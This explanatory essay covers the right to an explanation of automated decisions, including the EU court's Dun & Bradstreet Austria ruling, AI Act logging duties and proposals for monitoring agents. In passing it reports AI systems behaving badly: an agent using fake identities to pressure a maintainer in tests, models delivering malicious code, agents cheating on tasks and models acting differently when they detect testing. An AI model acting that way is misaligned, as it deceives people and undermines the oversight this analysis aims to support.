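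OpenAI has not shown that removing the reward stops the habit. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the model had already been trained, so the fall came from removing the playful instructions, not from removing the reward. OpenAI then removed the reward from its training and filtered creature words out of the data, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

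OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model could not provide a test. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is consistent with the habit having spread through training, but it does not rule out other causes. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward and count how often each mentions goblins. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

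## A refused phone contract: the right to an explanation and the records it needs

OpenAI decided how much to explain about the flattery and the goblins, and it addressed the public. In the European Union, a person can sometimes demand an explanation of a computer's decision about them. The leading case on this right began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's ability to pay.

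The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer (CK in the court papers) that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal the score was supposed to explain.

In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by neither explaining the logic nor giving adequate reasons why it could not. The company claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the company had to do. The court answered in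 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) in February 2025, more than five years after the first decision.

### What the Court requires

The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, because otherwise she cannot effectively contest the decision. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated.

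A formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested explaining a credit profile by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company could tell CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. It must also explain why the refusal did not match the good score.

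An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for much more, including CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against them.

Such a list may contain other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. In either case, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

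The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but CK may never see the evidence needed to tell whether hers is faithful. An authority or court would have to check it for her, and would need the technical skill to do so. The Court also left the outcome of her case to the Austrian judges, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### If an assistant had made the decision

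A credit formula gives the same score whenever someone enters the same data. Suppose the operator instead gives each application to an assistant, which reads it and answers "accept" or "refuse". The judgment does not discuss such a system, but its wording can be applied to one. Here are some invented refusal rates for CK's application and two altered versions of it:

| Application | Refusal rate |
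|---|---|
| As submitted | 30% |
| With an address in another district | 10% |
| With two more years in the same job | 28% |

The operator could truthfully tell CK only that another address would have cut her chance of refusal from 30% to 10%, not that it would have led to acceptance. By the same reasoning as for the sore throat and the soup, the probability that the address made the difference in her case is between 67% and 100%. The comparison is still useful because CK can object to the use of her address, which may stand in for something the operator is not allowed to consider.

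The operator would have to run the assistant many times to get these figures. A hundred runs of each version would be enough to detect the effect of the address, but detecting the effect of the job would take about 4,000 of each.

The random draw was also part of the procedure actually applied. A complete explanation would therefore tell CK that the assistant accepts her application seven times out of ten and that she was unlucky. That explanation is concise and easy to understand, but it identifies nothing in her data that she could correct. Her best objection would be that the operator should not let chance decide.

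The operator could remove the randomness by always taking the most likely answer, on a server that always rounds the same way. This would make the result repeatable, but the reason for it would be no better. If "refuse" had a probability of 50.1%, CK would be refused every time, even though the model had scored the two answers almost equally.

The Court's wording requires the reasons given for a refusal to match the model's computation. If the assistant wrote a reason for each refusal, the reasons would be easy to produce and would read well, but they might not match, as the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues showed.

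By the time CK asks, the operator may also have switched to a newer model or changed the instructions. The expert's check needed a year of scores from one rule, and few assistants stay the same for a year. The operator would have to keep the old version running or run the tests at each refusal. If it rents the model from another company, it may be unable to keep the old version, and it has no access to the activations either way.

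### The AI Act and its uncertain starting date

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, what role the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit checks on individuals are on the high-risk list, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

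The new right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect for this reason. It could still matter when a human makes the final decision. CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions that a computer makes alone, while Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. That seems to cover a refusal by a clerk who has read the assistant's recommendation.

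The Act also requires logs, which are automatic records of what a system did. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed many of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | The deployer | August 2, 2026, at least formally |
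| Build the system so that it can keep logs (Article 12) | The provider, which develops it or has it developed | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Article 19) | The provider, for logs under its control | The same two dates |

It is uncertain when people can start using the right to an explanation. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so its date has not moved. But the rule for which systems count as high-risk is in the postponed part. A company could argue that no system legally belongs to that category before December 2027, so nobody can use the right until then. A court would have to settle this.

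The Act also exempts older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules apply, its operators have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using a 2027 credit program indefinitely if the program stayed unchanged. An assistant is less likely to stay unchanged, but the exemption does not specify whether a new model or a revised prompt counts as a significant change.

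The older right, under the GDPR, may change too. The EU was still negotiating amendments to that law when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What a log has to hold

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help to identify risks, follow a product after its release and monitor its operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those contents include the times of use and the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for a credit check, so a log could meet the requirement and still be useless for explaining CK's refusal.

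The necessary contents depend on what an investigator wants to do:

| Purpose | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Find out what the agent did | Every action and result, with times |
| Restart it from one step and count the outcomes | Also the full context at that step, the available tools, the settings and the model version |
| Reproduce the original computation exactly | Also the batch size at each step, the chip type and the software versions |

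For the second and third purposes, the investigator also needs the model itself. If the agent's software shortened the context during the run, the log must include the shortened text.

Text takes up little space. If each application and the assistant's reasoning come to 5,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, a million applications would fit into 20 gigabytes. Activations take up far more. In a network with 60 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer, they come to nearly a megabyte per token, or almost five gigabytes for one application. It is therefore more practical to save the text and recompute the activations when needed. This requires keeping every old model available for as long as people can dispute its decisions, which may be the largest cost.

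Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the minimum storage period as six months. CK's case was in the courts for more than five years, so a provider that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted hers long before the ruling.

Longer storage is worse for privacy. CK's log would contain everything in her application, and the log of an agent that manages someone's email would contain messages from people who never agreed to use it. Removing personal details protects people but can also remove evidence. If the operator deletes CK's address from the log, nobody can test whether it mattered. The Court's solution for trade secrets might work here too, with the operator encrypting the full log and opening it only for an authority or a court.

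Even a complete record of what the assistant did may omit failures in how people worked with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or nominal oversight. For example, the assistant's transcript would not show that a clerk had approved every refusal after two seconds.

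### Agents that act on other people's websites

CK at least knew which company had refused her. When an agent sends an email or edits a public file, the person affected may not know that it was an agent, or whose it was. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed three measures for such situations:

- An agent identifier tells the other party that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one.
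- An activity log records what the agent received and did.
- Real-time monitoring analyses the activity while it happens, so that someone can stop it.

The aim is to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper distinguishes this from explaining why a system produced a particular output, but such an explanation often depends on that information. If an agent books a flight, the airline can see only the requests its website receives, while the company running the agent can see all the agent's inputs and actions. With an identifier for the agent, the airline would know whose log to ask for.

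An identifier could have exposed the fake identities that Mythos 5 used in AISI's tests, but only if the agent's software had attached it to every request, the model had been unable to remove it, and the website had shown it to the software maintainer who was being pressured. Identifiers don't help much against someone who runs an open model on their own computer and leaves them out. For large deployments of that kind, Chan and colleagues consider whether the companies that supply the computing power could help. Agents can also start other agents, and the paper found no established method for detecting this.

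The paper does not call for immediate adoption, because the same measures could invade users' privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes further and urges governments to support standards for identifiers that also show which developer is accountable. It notes that researchers have avoided the privacy problem by studying agents on test tasks, though these may miss what happens with real customers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software can automatically record everything an agent does, which is an advantage over human employees. But the records are hard to use because agents work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision.

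Developers disclose little about any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 45 items for each of 30 widely used agents. It found nothing for 17% of all items and 56% of the safety items (135 of 240). Only four agents came with safety tests of the agent itself and not just of the model inside it. By default, most agents do not tell the people they deal with that they are AI.

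A blank in the index does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A year earlier, in *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about safety. The two editions selected agents by different rules, so their figures cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

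Nearly all 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A business that uses one of these agents may therefore owe its customers an explanation while another company holds much of the evidence, sometimes including the raw chain of thought.

### Reporting an incident before anyone can explain it

Some American states require developers to report serious failures to the authorities, whether or not anyone affected asks. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers have 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law requires reports only of critical safety incidents, so a refused phone contract would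 not qualify.

If both periods had started when Anthropic found the PyPI run, on July 24, 2026, the 72 hours would have ended on July 27 and the 15 days on August 8. Anthropic did not withdraw its first explanation until September, so a report filed by either deadline would probably have described the actions correctly but given the wrong reason for them.

Short deadlines still make sense. PyPI needed to know within hours that the package was harmful, whatever the model's reasons were. But the first report should keep the record of events separate from the explanation, and the authority should expect a correction. The authority should also make sure the developer preserves the model and the full transcript, because Anthropic could not have corrected itself without them.

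### Publishing rates instead of reasons

Another option is to publish how often each model misbehaves, as AISI did when it reported how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code in simulated exercises. Suppose a public tracker did the same for cheating and showed that, across 25 test scenarios, one agent cheated in 1% of its runs and another in 50% (these figures are invented). A company could choose between them without knowing why either one cheats. With a few hundred runs of each, such a wide gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

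An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them, though. If every scenario counts equally, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. The first agent would be safe for a customer whose work never resembles that one scenario, but useless for a customer whose work always does. The rates also come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer could even train a model to do well on the tracker's kind of scenario without making it more honest elsewhere.

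Publishing the rate for each scenario would solve the first problem, and testing with new, unpublished scenarios would reduce the last. Rates from real use would be better still, but only the companies running the agents have the logs to calculate them.

### Whether a rate can replace a reason

Someone who could have either an explanation or rates and records, but not both, would have good grounds for choosing the rates and records. An explanation can be convincing and false, and the person who receives it usually cannot check it. The explanation CK received was visibly wrong only because it contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score with an invented reason, she would probably have believed it. Publishing a false rate is riskier, because anyone with access to the system can measure the rate again.

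Rates also reveal harm that no single explanation would show. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over several years, whose bias might become apparent only across many companies. Each rejected applicant could get a reasonable explanation, such as a lack of experience, while the totals showed that the agent overlooked inexperience in applicants from other groups. A regulator with good records can also correct a system for everybody, which matters because few people will spend years in court over a €10 contract.

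However, even if the company had published that it misjudges only 1% of people, CK could not tell whether she was one of them. If her file contained the wrong date of birth, the overall rate would hardly change, and she would not think of correcting the date unless someone told her that it had counted against her. The Court similarly reasoned that people need the right to an explanation because they cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, makes the same argument for Article 86. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

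That reply is convincing for decisions about individuals. A low error rate is a good reason to use a system, but it does not justify a particular error. Rates are more useful for questions that no individual can answer, such as whether the system should be used at all.

With an assistant, the operator can also calculate a rate for one person by running her application many times. CK would learn that her application fails 30% of the time, mostly because of her address. To get these figures, the operator needs the log and the old model, as it does for any other explanation.

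The operator could go further and run the assistant many times on each application, then go with the majority. An application with a 30% refusal rate would be refused about 8% of the time with 11 runs, but almost never with 101. This removes most of the luck, but it also magnifies any bias. If a certain address raised the refusal rate from 40% to 60% in a single run, it would raise the rate from about 2% to 98% with a majority of 101 runs. People with that address would be much worse off than with a single run. But the operator could no longer blame chance, and it could give them the kind of explanation the Court suggested, that with another address they would almost certainly have got the contract.
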